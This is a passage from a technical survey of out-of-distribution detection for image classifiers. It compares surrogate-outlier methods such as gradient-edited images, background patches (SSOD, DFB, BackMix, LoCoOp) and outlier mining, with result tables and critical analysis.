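| Gradient added | 40.8 / 91.9 | 47.9 / 89.8 |

On Car, adding the gradient led to a third fewer accepted outliers than subtracting it. Subtraction was no better than using the plain confidence of an ordinary classifier, which had an FPR95 of 58.2%. On Aircraft, the three versions had similar FPR95 values, and the advantage of adding the gradient appeared only in AUROC.

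Regmi defines the penalty as the divergence of the predictions from the uniform distribution but gives the derivative of the reverse divergence, which is equivalent to outlier exposure. The difference matters for surrogates classified with very high confidence. With the formula as printed, the push in the example above would be about 0.01 for the added gradient and 0.18 for the subtracted one, which would favor subtraction. The argument for difficult surrogates therefore holds only if training follows the stated derivative.

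It is also unclear how much adding a gradient destroys the object. The appendix lists an $\alpha$ of 0.1 for Car, compared with 300 to 30 for Waterbirds. The sizes of the gradients may also differ, but the edited cars could still be recognizable. In that case, ASCOOD would be training the classifier to be less confident when the evidence for a class is exaggerated, and the removal of class features would explain little of its success on cars.

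### When shuffling works better

For the CIFAR datasets, Regmi does not add gradients but moves pixels around within the picture. This keeps their colors and destroys their arrangement. FPR95 in percent, at the best setting for each type of surrogate, was:

| Surrogates | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels shuffled | 7.7 | 34.2 |
| Most influential pixels shuffled | 7.8 | 29.9 |
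| Gradient added | 9.3 | 39.2 |
| Random noise added | 8.6 | 42.6 |

Regmi's explanation is that gradients locate the object reliably only when the classifier is accurate, and the CIFAR-100 classifier is right only about 77% of the time. Shuffling the wrong region still ruins part of the picture, whereas adding a poor gradient may have little effect. But accuracy cannot be the whole reason, because gradient addition was no better than shuffling on CIFAR-10, where the classifier is about 95% accurate, slightly more than the one for Car.

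Shuffling influential pixels worked no better than shuffling random ones on CIFAR-10, but it helped by about 4 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result matches the small benefit of targeting KIRBY's masks on that dataset.

It helped more on Waterbirds, where the background predicts the class in 90% of training images. FPR95 on shared-background outliers, in percent, depended on both the location and the amount of shuffling:

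| Share of pixels shuffled | Most influential pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.2 | 19.5 |
| 10% | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| 20% | 20.9 | 30.2 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| 100% | 45.2 | 45.2 |

The classifier accepted more empty lakes and forests as the shuffling destroyed more scenery. For the same amount of shuffling, random shuffling damages more scenery and less of the bird, and it was worse by 4 to 10 points. The training procedure was otherwise the same, so the table isolates the effect of the surrogates better than a comparison between complete methods.

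The background alone may not fully explain these results. Detection of conventional outliers also worsened, from 15.4% to 36.1% with the influential pixels, which suggests that any surrogate closer to a real photograph is more useful. In addition, a bird often covers more than 5% of the picture, so the best surrogates in the table probably still contain a recognizable bird with some scrambled patches.

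### Results on shared backgrounds

With gradient addition, ASCOOD had an FPR95 of 11.4% on Waterbirds:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 60.4 | 56.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 33.3 | 100.0 |
| ASCOOD | 11.4 | 42.6 |

Outlier exposure used car photographs as surrogates, which contain no birds and little water. They helped on Waterbirds, but on CelebA the classifier accepted every bald man. Car photographs are a weak choice for both tasks, so the table shows the effect of unsuitable surrogates more than any limit of outlier exposure.

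ASCOOD's lead on Waterbirds has several sources. It standardizes the features and uses ODIN as its rejection score, with settings that Regmi tuned on a separate set of outliers and over a wider range than the benchmark normally allows. When the same procedure used images with all their pixels shuffled as surrogates, FPR95 was 45.2%, worse than outlier exposure, so the choice of surrogate accounts for much of the improvement. All these classifiers started from networks trained on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbor score in the SPROD comparison had a lower error on Waterbirds than ASCOOD, 4.8% versus 11.4%, but the two tests differ too much to rank the methods.

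The CelebA figure does not support the case for gradients. According to the appendix of the earlier version, the 42.6% came from surrogates made by adding random noise to the entire photograph. Gradient addition gave 46.6%, and shuffling the most influential pixels gave 47.3%. Noise alters the hair and the rest of the face alike, so preserving the misleading cue while removing the class feature was not the best strategy here. Regmi suggests only that noisy copies of training images are also difficult surrogates. On Waterbirds, noise did poorly, with a best FPR95 of 36.5%.

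### Inpainting, generation and gradients compared

The three ways of editing an image make different demands:

| | KIRBY | SONA | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What replaces the object | A smooth continuation of the surroundings | An object of another class, sometimes incomplete | The same object with distorted or shuffled pixels |
| Outside knowledge | None beyond the trained classifier | Stable Diffusion and captions for unknown classes | None for CIFAR; a pretrained network for the other datasets |
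| Making the surrogates | Milliseconds per small image, once | About 8 hours for 200,000 images on eight graphics processors, once | An extra gradient calculation at every training step |
| Classifier | Unchanged; a small rejector is trained | Retrained or fine-tuned | Retrained or fine-tuned |

SONA takes a little over one second per image on a single processor, far longer than inpainting. It is still faster than generating each image from pure noise, because it starts partway through the process. Du and colleagues needed about 10 hours to generate 100,000 images on older hardware. Training the classifier on SONA's surrogates took about five hours instead of four.

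Retraining has not lowered accuracy much so far. ASCOOD's classifiers scored within 0.7 points of ordinary ones on the general and shared-background datasets and 1.5 to 1.8 points higher on Car and Aircraft. But retraining does change the classifier's predictions on individual images, which can matter to an operator who has already validated a system. KIRBY avoids this by leaving the classifier frozen.

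A generator's usefulness also depends on its training data. Regmi objects that methods of this kind work less well in very novel domains, and a generator trained on few microscope slides or radar images would presumably be poor at replacing an object in one. ASCOOD, by contrast, needs only the classifier's training images and their labels.

Direct comparisons between these methods are scarce. Regmi tested ASCOOD against Dream-OOD with 100 ImageNet classes, using the energy score for both. Average FPR95 was 23.1% for ASCOOD and 36.0% for Dream-OOD, but almost the entire gap came from one outlier set:

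| Method | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 14.5 | 60.7 | 32.7 |
| ASCOOD | 18.1 | 25.2 | 26.0 |

Without Textures, the averages are 22.1% for ASCOOD and 23.6% for Dream-OOD. On SSB-hard, which contains the near outliers, their AUROCs are nearly equal, at 83.9% and 83.3%.

Regmi's tables leave out SONA, and SONA's tables include neither KIRBY nor ASCOOD. An indirect comparison is possible on CIFAR-100, where both papers follow the OpenOOD benchmark and list practically identical results for the standard scores. AUROC in percent was:

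| Outliers | Energy | ASCOOD | SONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 79.2 | 98.6 | 80.8 |
| SVHN house numbers | 82.0 | 89.9 | 99.4 |
| Textures | 78.4 | 87.0 | 92.3 |
| Places365 scenes | 79.5 | 81.9 | 96.7 |

The last row is the most relevant to familiar backgrounds, because Places365 consists of natural and built scenery. ASCOOD improved on the energy score by only 2 points there, and KIRBY also had its weakest CIFAR-100 result on this set. SONA gained 17 points. Training on realistic scenes with the wrong object may teach a classifier to reject scenes better than training on smeared or scrambled ones, but SONA's generator was also trained on an enormous number of landscapes and rooms, and these results cannot separate the two explanations. On Tiny ImageNet, the near outliers for CIFAR-100, SONA's AUROC was 84.1%, only 2 points above plain confidence.

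## Using background regions as outliers without making new images

The background of a training photograph, such as the water around a ship, can serve as a surrogate outlier. Several methods use background regions directly, without inpainting, an image generator or gradient edits. Some select background positions in the network's feature grid, and one copies pieces of scenery from one training image onto another. All of them must identify which parts of a picture are background, and most use the classifier to do so.

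### Shrinking the features of background positions

Ye and colleagues start from an ordinary trained classifier. Its final layer can classify a single position in the feature grid as well as the pooled average. A position $j$ counts as background if the probability of the image's true class there is below a threshold $\delta$:

$$p_j(y \mid x) < \delta$$

The threshold is the probability of guessing the class at random, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. A position counts as background when its predicted probability for the true class is below the threshold.

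The classifier then trains for a few more epochs with an added penalty on the length of the background features:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} \max\big(0,\ \lVert z_j\rVert - \mu\big)$$

$B$ is the set of background positions, $\lambda$ is 1, and $\mu$ is a length between 1 and 3 below which the penalty stops.

Shorter features lower confidence because they bring the logits closer together. The difference between the logits of classes $k$ and $m$ is $(w_k - w_m)\cdot z$ plus a constant, and the first term is at most $\lVert w_k - w_m\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert$. This limit still applies after pooling because the average of short vectors is also short. In the earlier ship example, open water had a "ship" logit of 6 and a confidence of 98%, while a ship in a dry dock had a confidence of 58%. If training cut the water features to a third of their length, the logit would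 fall to 2 and the confidence to 45%. A threshold between 45% and 58% could then accept the ship and reject the water.

However, the selection rule may miss that water. Each water position in the example contributes 6 to "ship", so the classifier gives it a "ship" probability of 98%, far above the threshold. In a picture of a ship, the water therefore counts as part of the object. The penalty applies to the water only in pictures of other classes, such as a bird on a lake, where the same water has a "bird" probability of 0.2%. Like reweighting, the method depends on training images that break the pattern. Real scenery is rarely as misleading as this example. Ye and colleagues' heat maps show that fine-tuning reduced the network's response to flowers and branches around butterflies and birds.

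Applying the same rejection score before and after fine-tuning isolates the effect of the training. FPR95 in percent, averaged over the outlier sets, was:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 41.0 → 19.8 | 78.3 → 48.4 | 68.3 → 41.6 |
| Energy | 26.7 → 15.8 | 69.4 → 35.2 | 59.9 → 33.4 |
| ReAct | 27.8 → 15.4 | 50.6 → 34.8 | 44.1 → 31.8 |

ReAct caps unusually large features before calculating the energy. It helped much less once fine-tuning had already shortened many of those features.

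Ye and colleagues say that the method works best when outliers resemble the training images, as natural scenes do. The results for individual outlier sets support this only partly. With ReAct and ImageNet-100, fine-tuning cut FPR95 from 47.6% to 25.9% on SUN, a collection of scenes, but also from 50.9% to 30.0% on Textures, which has little scenery. With CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 43.1% to 10.5% on house numbers but only from 70.8% to 69.9% on Places365, where KIRBY was also weak.

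The threshold $\delta$ matters on small images. On CIFAR-100, the method was stable for $\delta$ between 0.007 and 0.012, but at 0.005 or below it found too few background features to help much. On ImageNet-100, higher thresholds continued to work well, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the images having more background.

### Training an output to recognize background

Pei (2023), in *Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-distribution Data*, uses similar positions to train a binary rejector. The method, SSOD (Self-supervised Sampling for OOD Detection), treats positions where the true class has a probability below 5% as surrogate outliers and those at 95% or above as ID examples. It ignores the rest. An extra output on the classifier learns to separate the two groups while the classifier trains. For a new image, this output receives the pooled features and estimates the probability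 that the image is ID.

The 5% limit is half the probability that a uniform guess gives each class on CIFAR-10, but 50 times that probability on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, a position can therefore become a surrogate outlier even if the true class is the most likely class there.

Training on single positions and testing on their average also makes small objects harder to distinguish from background. Suppose the extra output is linear and gives 5 to each object position and $-5$ to each background position. A ship that covers 4 of 16 positions scores $-2.5$, well above open water at $-5$. A distant ship that covers one position scores about $-4.4$, so a threshold that accepts the ship and rejects the water must fall in the narrow range between $-5$ and $-4.4$.

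SSOD greatly improved detection with ImageNet as the training set, with an average FPR95 of 31.9%, compared with 58.4% for the energy score and 67.0% for confidence. On CIFAR-10, the average was 5.2%, compared with 38.0% for energy. Pei enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels to obtain enough background positions.

SSOD had more trouble with unknown objects. On ImageNet-O, which mainly contains images that fool classifiers, it accepted 79.8% of the images, while ReAct accepted 72.9%. SSOD's training data contain scenery and known objects but no unknown ones, so training doesn't determine how SSOD should treat an unknown object, as with the cow on the lawn in the earlier example.

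Pei also measured what happens when the extra output receives more weight in the loss. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and Places as the outliers, the results in percent were:

| Weight of the extra output | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Accuracy on known classes | 94.3 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 91.4 |

Up to a weight of 1.0, detection improved while the other measure barely worsened. Above 1.0, both got worse, although Pei describes the table as a trade-off between them. Places was also one of the final test sets, so its 7.4% is probably somewhat optimistic.

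### Scoring object and background separately

Ding and Pang (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Disentangled Foreground and Background Features*, give background a class of its own. Their method, DFB, has four steps:

1. It draws a class activation map for each training image and marks every pixel below half of the maximum as background.
2. It trains a network to label each pixel with one of the $K$ known classes or with class $K+1$, "background".
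3. It turns this network into an image classifier by replacing the step that enlarges the feature grid with global average pooling. Both versions use the same weights, so the change needs no further training.
4. It adds the background logit, divided by 2.5, to an existing outlier score computed from the other $K$ logits. (For scores based on probabilities, it uses the logarithm of the background logit.)

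Pooling averages the background logit over all positions, so it should rise with the share of the picture that looks like background. An ablation compared the energy score of an ordinary classifier, the background logit alone and the combination. FPR95 in percent was:

| Training set | Outliers | Energy | Background alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 42.0 | 38.2 | 19.9 |
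| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 19.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 25.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.3 | 89.2 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 36.8 | 26.6 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 74.8 | 26.6 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 39.2 | 0.5 | 7.1 |

The background logit separated Textures images from the known classes almost perfectly. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, it failed to detect CIFAR-10 images as outliers, with an FPR95 of 89.2%. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, it did slightly better than the energy score. Ding and Pang attribute its weaker results on this pair to the similar backgrounds of the two datasets. If so, the score would be weakest on outliers that share a background with a known class. However, similar backgrounds alone do not explain why detection was so much harder when CIFAR-100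 was the training set.

The table fits another explanation equally well. Most images in Textures and Places365 lack a prominent object, while nearly all CIFAR images have one. The background logit may just detect pictures that are all background, in which case it would reject a picture of open sea. Testing it on empty scenes with familiar backgrounds, such as the land and water pictures used with Waterbirds, would show which explanation is right.

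The best balance between the two scores also depends on the outliers. Giving the background less weight improved detection of CIFAR-10 images but worsened detection of Places365 images, and a developer would not know in advance which kind they would encounter.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) offers a way to check whether scores of this kind depend on objects. In object detection, where a system locates objects with boxes, the standard benchmark takes its ID images and outliers from different datasets, so a score can separate them without using any information about the objects. The paper therefore compares scores on boxes that contain no object. If a score describes objects, its AUROC on these boxes should be 50%, and a departure in either direction means it responds to something else in the images. A similar comparison of empty regions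 from CIFAR-100 and Places365 would show how much of DFB's result comes from differences between the two datasets.

The ablation also takes its energy figures from the original classifier rather than from the network that DFB trained to label pixels, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training. Mask quality mattered little, as it did for KIRBY. Replacing the original activation maps with Grad-CAM lowered the average AUROC only from 91.1% to 90.8%.

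### Pasting scenery and keeping the label

BackMix, by Wang and colleagues, trains on mixed pictures but never labels anything an outlier. It takes two images from the current training batch, hides the 25% of the second image that most supports its class, and copies a square patch from the result. The patch is half the image's width and height, and it replaces the same area of the first image, which keeps its label. If $x_T$ is the first image and $x_B$ the second, the mixed image is

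$$\tilde x = M \odot (1 - C_B)\odot x_B + (1-M)\odot x_T, \qquad \tilde y = y_T$$

where $M$ marks the patch and $C_B$ marks the hidden object. The activation maps come from the classifier in training and are poor at first, so BackMix averages them over successive steps.

The paper argues that unrelated backgrounds act as outliers through pooling. Suppose the class is $+1$ or $-1$, the object's feature equals the class, and the background's feature is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. If pooling weights both equally, their average is 0 in half of all pictures, so it gives no information about the class in those pictures. The network can avoid this by always setting the background feature to 0, which makes the average 0.5 or $-0.5$, or by storing background and object in separate features. Both solutions lower the cross-entropy loss. If the background always matched the class, the average would be 1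 or $-1$, and training would not push the network to suppress the background.

Wang and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information, where $z_f$ and $z_b$ are the pooled object and background features and $z_g$ is their combination:

$$I(y; z_g) = I(y; z_f) - I(y; z_f \mid z_g)$$

The last term is the class information that mixing destroys. It is zero if $z_b$ is constant or if the two features occupy separate subspaces. The equation assumes that the background is independent of both the object and the class, but ordinary photographs violate this assumption. The proof shows that the two solutions are optimal, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

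To test the argument, Wang and colleagues attached unrelated pictures to CIFAR-10 images. One version joined each training image and an unrelated picture into a single tall image. Another processed the two separately and averaged their final features. Both kept the original label and used no outlier loss. The comparison also includes ordinary outlier exposure with the same unrelated pictures, taken from 80 Million Tiny Images. With shrunken LSUN scenes as the test outliers, the results in percent were:

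| Training | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of feature length | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5 | 66.5 | 54.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.4 | 98.6 | 3.6 |
| Joined images | 98.7 | 98.9 | 6.4 |
| Averaged features | 98.7 | 98.9 | 5.6 |

This is good evidence for the pooling argument. The network was not explicitly trained to lower its confidence on the unrelated pictures, but it still learned to give outliers such short feature vectors that length alone separated them from ID images. The averaged version matters most because the two pictures were combined only at the pooling step.

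The test provides less evidence about backgrounds, because its unrelated pictures came from a huge external collection and included many kinds of objects, while BackMix uses only scenery from the training set. BackMix also leaves much of the link between background and class intact. In the ship picture with 16 positions, a patch covers four and replaces about three of the twelve water positions. The other nine still help predict "ship", although pasted water now also appears in pictures of other classes.

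The benefit of BackMix itself varied widely. With six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown, it raised the AUROC of plain confidence from 67.7% to 91.3%. Two more advanced methods already reached 89.8% and 90.7%, and BackMix raised them to 91.0% and 94.2%, so a weak baseline may account for much of the first gain. A comparison on larger photographs is more informative, because it includes other ways of covering or mixing images. With 10 classes from ImageNet as known and 20 as unknown, the results in percent were:

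| Training images | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 89.9 |
| Random squares erased (Cutout) | 95.7 | 90.4 |
| Patches and labels mixed (CutMix) | 96.8 | 89.7 |
| BackMix | 97.2 | 91.3 |

CutMix pastes whole patches, including any objects in them, and mixes the labels in proportion to patch area. It raised accuracy almost as much as BackMix but did not help detection. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mixed labels, though the objects in the patches could also contribute. Choosing backgrounds only from other classes made almost no difference. With CIFAR-10, AUROC was 90.9%, compared with 91.3% when backgrounds were chosen at random.

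### Background patches in vision-language models

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its features with the features of a text such as "a photo of a dog". CoOp, a method for adapting CLIP to a few labeled images, keeps the model fixed and replaces the words around the class name with learned vectors. These vectors can encode the background, so if the training dogs stand on grass, the text features for "dog" may become more similar to the features of grass.

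Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, add a loss to prevent this. CLIP divides a picture into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, and LoCoOp ranks all classes by their similarity to each patch. A patch counts as background if the true class is not among the top $K$, with $K$ set to 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. LoCoOp then pushes the class probabilities of these patches toward uniform by maximizing their entropy $H$:

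$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda\, H(p_j), \qquad \lambda = 0.25$$

Like outlier exposure, the loss asks for low confidence, but it applies to patches and changes only the learned text. Training takes about 1.4 times as long as CoOp. FPR95 in percent, using a score that combines the whole image with its best-matching patch, was:

| Labeled images per class | Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
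|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CoOp | 21.3 | 31.7 | 40.4 | 52.9 |
| 1 | LoCoOp | 24.6 | 25.6 | 34.0 | 49.9 |
| 16 | CoOp | 14.6 | 28.5 | 36.5 | 43.1 |
| 16 | LoCoOp | 16.1 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 42.3 |

The gains were largest on the two scene collections, and detection of iNaturalist's plants got slightly worse. One would expect this pattern if the loss removed familiar scenery from the class texts, and it fits that explanation better than the feature-shortening method's results do.

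At $K = 0$, LoCoOp treated every patch as background, including those showing the object, and detection deteriorated. Detection recovered once $K$ reached about 100 and stayed high up to 980, where LoCoOp selected only about one patch per image. A few clear examples of background therefore seem to be enough.

LoCoOp sometimes performs worse than CoOp. In tests by Wang and colleagues with 16 images per CIFAR-10 class, its AUROC was lower on both CIFAR-100 (90.4% against 91.1%) and house numbers (93.7% against 98.6%). CIFAR images must be greatly enlarged to fit CLIP, which may make individual patches hard to classify.

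### Why background patches should not count equally

LoCoOp gives every background patch the same weight. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background*, object that some backgrounds mislead the classifier more than others. Grass is much more common than airplanes in dog pictures, so it raises the "dog" probability of an unfamiliar image more and needs stronger suppression.

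Their method, FoBoR, estimates this from CLIP's attention, the internal weights that control how patches exchange information. Let $r_i$ be the attention between background patch $i$ and the summary of the whole image, scaled so that the values add up to 1. The patch's entropy term then receives the weight

$$w_i = \text{sigmoid}\big(5\, p(y \mid x)\, r_i\big)$$

The true-class probability $p(y \mid x)$ reduces the influence of attention in images that the model finds difficult.

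With many patches, this formula produces nearly equal weights. Suppose an image has 100 background patches and a true-class probability of 0.8. A patch with average attention, 0.01, gets a weight of 0.51, and a patch with ten times that attention gets 0.60. The weights also roughly halve the loss, and Li and colleagues multiply it by 0.2, while LoCoOp uses 0.25. Some of the benefit may therefore come from weaker suppression overall. A loss that weights all patches equally, at the same reduced strength, would test this, but FoBoR's component ablation does not include one.

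FoBoR also adjusts how the model trains on the object's patches. A husky's ears look like a wolf's, so training on them as evidence for "husky" could mislead the model. For each image, FoBoR finds the two most similar classes and the three object patches that most resemble them, then trains the model to split its prediction on those patches between the true class and the similar one.

With 16 images per class, average FPR95 was 30.6% for LoCoOp, 28.1% with the background weights, 30.1% with the object adjustment and 28.2% with both. Nearly all of the gain came from the background weights. The gain is modest, since LoCoOp's three runs had a standard deviation of 1.6 points and Miyai and colleagues originally reported 28.7% for LoCoOp. Other ways of measuring a patch's importance did worse than equal weights, with an FPR95 of 32.4% for gradients and 41.8% for Grad-CAM.

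### Objects mistaken for background

All these rules can select the wrong regions. *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) finds that large portions of what LoCoOp-style selection extracts belong to the object, which harms detection. Its method, SCT, keeps the same selection but adjusts how much each image contributes to the classification loss and to the outlier loss. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) changes the selection with a method called Mambo, which learns a text prompt for "background", relies less on similarity to the classes, and extracts a different number of patches from each image. In Li and colleagues' comparison with 16 images per class, FPR95 was 29.3% for SCT and 27.1% for Mambo. With one image per class, SCT did worse than LoCoOp (38.7% compared with 35.5%).

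A second known class in the picture causes a different error. If a photograph labeled "dog" also shows a car, the car's patches have a low "dog" probability, so a rule that checks only the labeled class treats them as background. Ye and colleagues' loss would shorten the car's features, SSOD would label them as outliers, and LoCoOp would push them away from the text for "car". A rule could exclude from the background every patch that strongly resembles any known class. But if the classifier mistakes the water behind a bird for a ship, that rule would exclude the water too, because the class probabilities alone can't distinguish it from a real ship.

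Background regions can also be poor surrogates. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that healthy tissue often looks quite unlike a lesion, while lesions from unknown diseases often resemble known ones. Learning to reject healthy tissue may therefore do little to help a rejector recognize a new disease. The paper instead uses patches from the lesion's boundary as surrogates.

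### The cost of ignoring useful scenery

Scenery such as the grass behind a dog helps a classifier in ordinary use, so suppressing it could lower accuracy. Miyai and colleagues give this reason for the small loss they measured with 16 images per class. Accuracy on known classes, in percent, changed as follows:

| Method | Known classes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSOD | CIFAR-10 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
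| DFB | CIFAR-10 | 97.3 | 97.1 |
| DFB | CIFAR-100 | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| BackMix | CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| LoCoOp, 1 image per class | ImageNet | 66.2 | 66.9 |
| LoCoOp, 16 images per class | ImageNet | 72.1 | 71.7 |

Ye and colleagues evaluated their method using only FPR95 and AUROC, which do not show a loss of accuracy. LoCoOp improved accuracy with one image per class, probably because the patches provide extra training signal when labels are scarce.

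The selection rules may themselves limit the loss of accuracy, but they do so by leaving out the most misleading backgrounds. When grass strongly supports "dog", the classifier gives the grass a high "dog" probability, so the rules of Ye and colleagues, SSOD and LoCoOp tend to count it as part of the dog and don't use it as an outlier. FoBoR cannot correct this because it weights only the patches that LoCoOp's rule has already selected.

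*Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection* (2026) suppresses background more broadly. It uses activation maps to protect the regions that support the class, and trains the network so that its features no longer contain enough information to reconstruct the rest of the picture. But like KIRBY, it relies on activation maps, which have the same bias.

Removing the background more thoroughly can reduce accuracy further. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 3.7 points in Wang and colleagues' COCO experiment, which replaced the entire background.

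## Which surrogate outliers prepare a rejector for unseen ones

A badly chosen surrogate set can make rejection worse than having no surrogates at all. In their paper on BackMix, Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR classifiers by outlier exposure with four different image collections, then used the other CIFAR dataset as the test outliers. FPR95 and accuracy on the known classes, in percent, were:

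| Surrogates | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 95.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |
| Textures | 68.6 | 76.1 | 84.3 | 46.7 |
| LSUN scenes | 66.6 | 81.1 | 78.6 | 50.2 |
| Flowers | 65.2 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 49.7 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 23.2 | 95.4 | 60.1 | 75.9 |

Only the collection with many kinds of content helped. The narrow collections also reduced accuracy by 15 to 28 points, which is odd because outlier exposure normally barely reduces it. Some of the drop may therefore come from the training setup rather than the choice of images.

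An earlier experiment kept accuracy intact and still found that narrow surrogates fail to carry over. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, used a loss that equals the one in outlier exposure up to a constant. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as surrogates, and a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 as surrogates. FPR95 in percent changed as follows:

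| Test outliers | CIFAR-10 classifier | House-number classifier |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the surrogates' dataset | 86.3 → 0.2 | 52.6 → 0.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 86.4 → 90.1 | 51.0 → 0.0 |
| LSUN scenes | 86.0 → 89.5 | 53.7 → 0.0 |
| Random noise | 97.2 → 96.7 | 43.9 → 0.0 |

The CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject house numbers and almost nothing else, while the house-number classifier learned to reject all the outliers. House numbers look so unlike photographs that almost any rule separating them from one set of photographs also separates them from others. But a rule that separates CIFAR-10 from house numbers doesn't help the classifier reject Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures look much like those in CIFAR-10. How well a surrogate set works therefore depends on both the known classes and the unseen outliers.

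### Surrogates close to the known classes

Lee and colleagues concluded that surrogates should lie close to the training data. They illustrated this with two clusters of points in a plane. With 100 surrogates scattered over a square 100 units wide, the classifier remained overconfident around the clusters. With 100 surrogates scattered over a square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the clusters, and its confidence stayed low even outside that square, where there were no surrogates.

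The smaller square has 16% of the area, so the same 100 points cover it about six times as densely. The advantage grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, the same ratio of widths makes the density about 9,500 times as high, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions.

The approach relies on low confidence spreading outward from the surrogates. That happened in this example, but not in Vernekar and colleagues' earlier test with a narrow band of surrogates.

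To produce close surrogates for images, Lee and colleagues use a GAN. Its generator $G$ turns random numbers into images, and its discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is a real training image. They add one term to the usual objective:

$$\min_G \max_D\ \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\text{KL}(U \,\|\, p(y \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

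The first term favors images to which the classifier gives nearly uniform probabilities $U$, and the last two favor images that resemble the training data. Images that meet both criteria should lie at the edge of the known classes. The classifier and the GAN train in alternation, so the method needs no outside images.

The generator is designed to find images that already receive low confidence, so the classifier can learn little from them, as with ASCOOD's subtracted gradients.

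With LSUN scenes as outliers, the method lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 from 86.0% to 60.9%. However, Lee and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each set of test outliers, using 1,000 of its images. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and tested one network on all the outlier sets. They then fine-tuned that network with real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. FPR95 in percent, here the share of ID images wrongly flagged, was:

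| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3 | 66.6 |
| With GAN images | 37.3 | 66.2 |
| With GAN images, then real photographs | 11.8 | 49.0 |

The GAN images were of little use without tuning on the test outliers. One reason may be the gaps in coverage that Vernekar and colleagues found even in two dimensions.

A much stronger generator makes closeness to the training images more useful, but only up to a point. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) uses Stable Diffusion. Its method, NCIS, finds a numerical caption for each training image that leads the generator to reproduce it. It then models how these captions vary within each class and draws new ones from the unlikely edge of that range. For the class "leopard", one result is a boot in leopard print. As Doorenbos and colleagues moved the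 new captions closer to the usual ones, detection on CIFAR-100 improved at first, then got worse once the surrogates became too similar to the training images.

### Choosing the outliers that the rejector finds hard

A large collection of photographs already contains some images that resemble the known classes, so a developer can search for them instead of generating them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, call this outlier mining. Their rejector has a reject class, and before each epoch the method selects new surrogates in three steps:

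1. It draws 400,000 random candidates from 80 Million Tiny Images.
2. It sorts them by the current probability of the reject class, lowest first, so that the candidates most easily mistaken for known classes lead the list.
3. It skips a fraction $q$ of the list and takes the next 100,000.

Chen and colleagues also slightly alter half of the surrogates in whatever way most misleads the network, because they want the rejector to withstand deliberate attacks.

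A simplified model shows why most of the training on random surrogates can be wasted. In the model, ID images form a round Gaussian cluster, and the rejector accepts everything within a certain distance of a center it must learn. A small share $\nu$ of the auxiliary images lies just outside the cluster. Another share $\nu$ consists of ID images included by mistake, and the rest lie far away.

Suppose the cluster has a radius of 10, and two rejectors each accept everything within 10 of their own centers. The good rejector is centered on the cluster, and the bad one is off by 6. Both reject an outlier at a distance of 100, so it is useless for telling them apart in training. An outlier 12 from the true center, in the direction of the bad rejector's shift, is only 6 from the bad center, so the bad rejector accepts it and the good one rejects it. With 1,000 auxiliary images and $\nu = 1\%$, 980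 are uninformative and at most 10 favor the good rejector. The 10 stray ID images count against the good rejector, because it accepts all of them while the bad one accepts only some.

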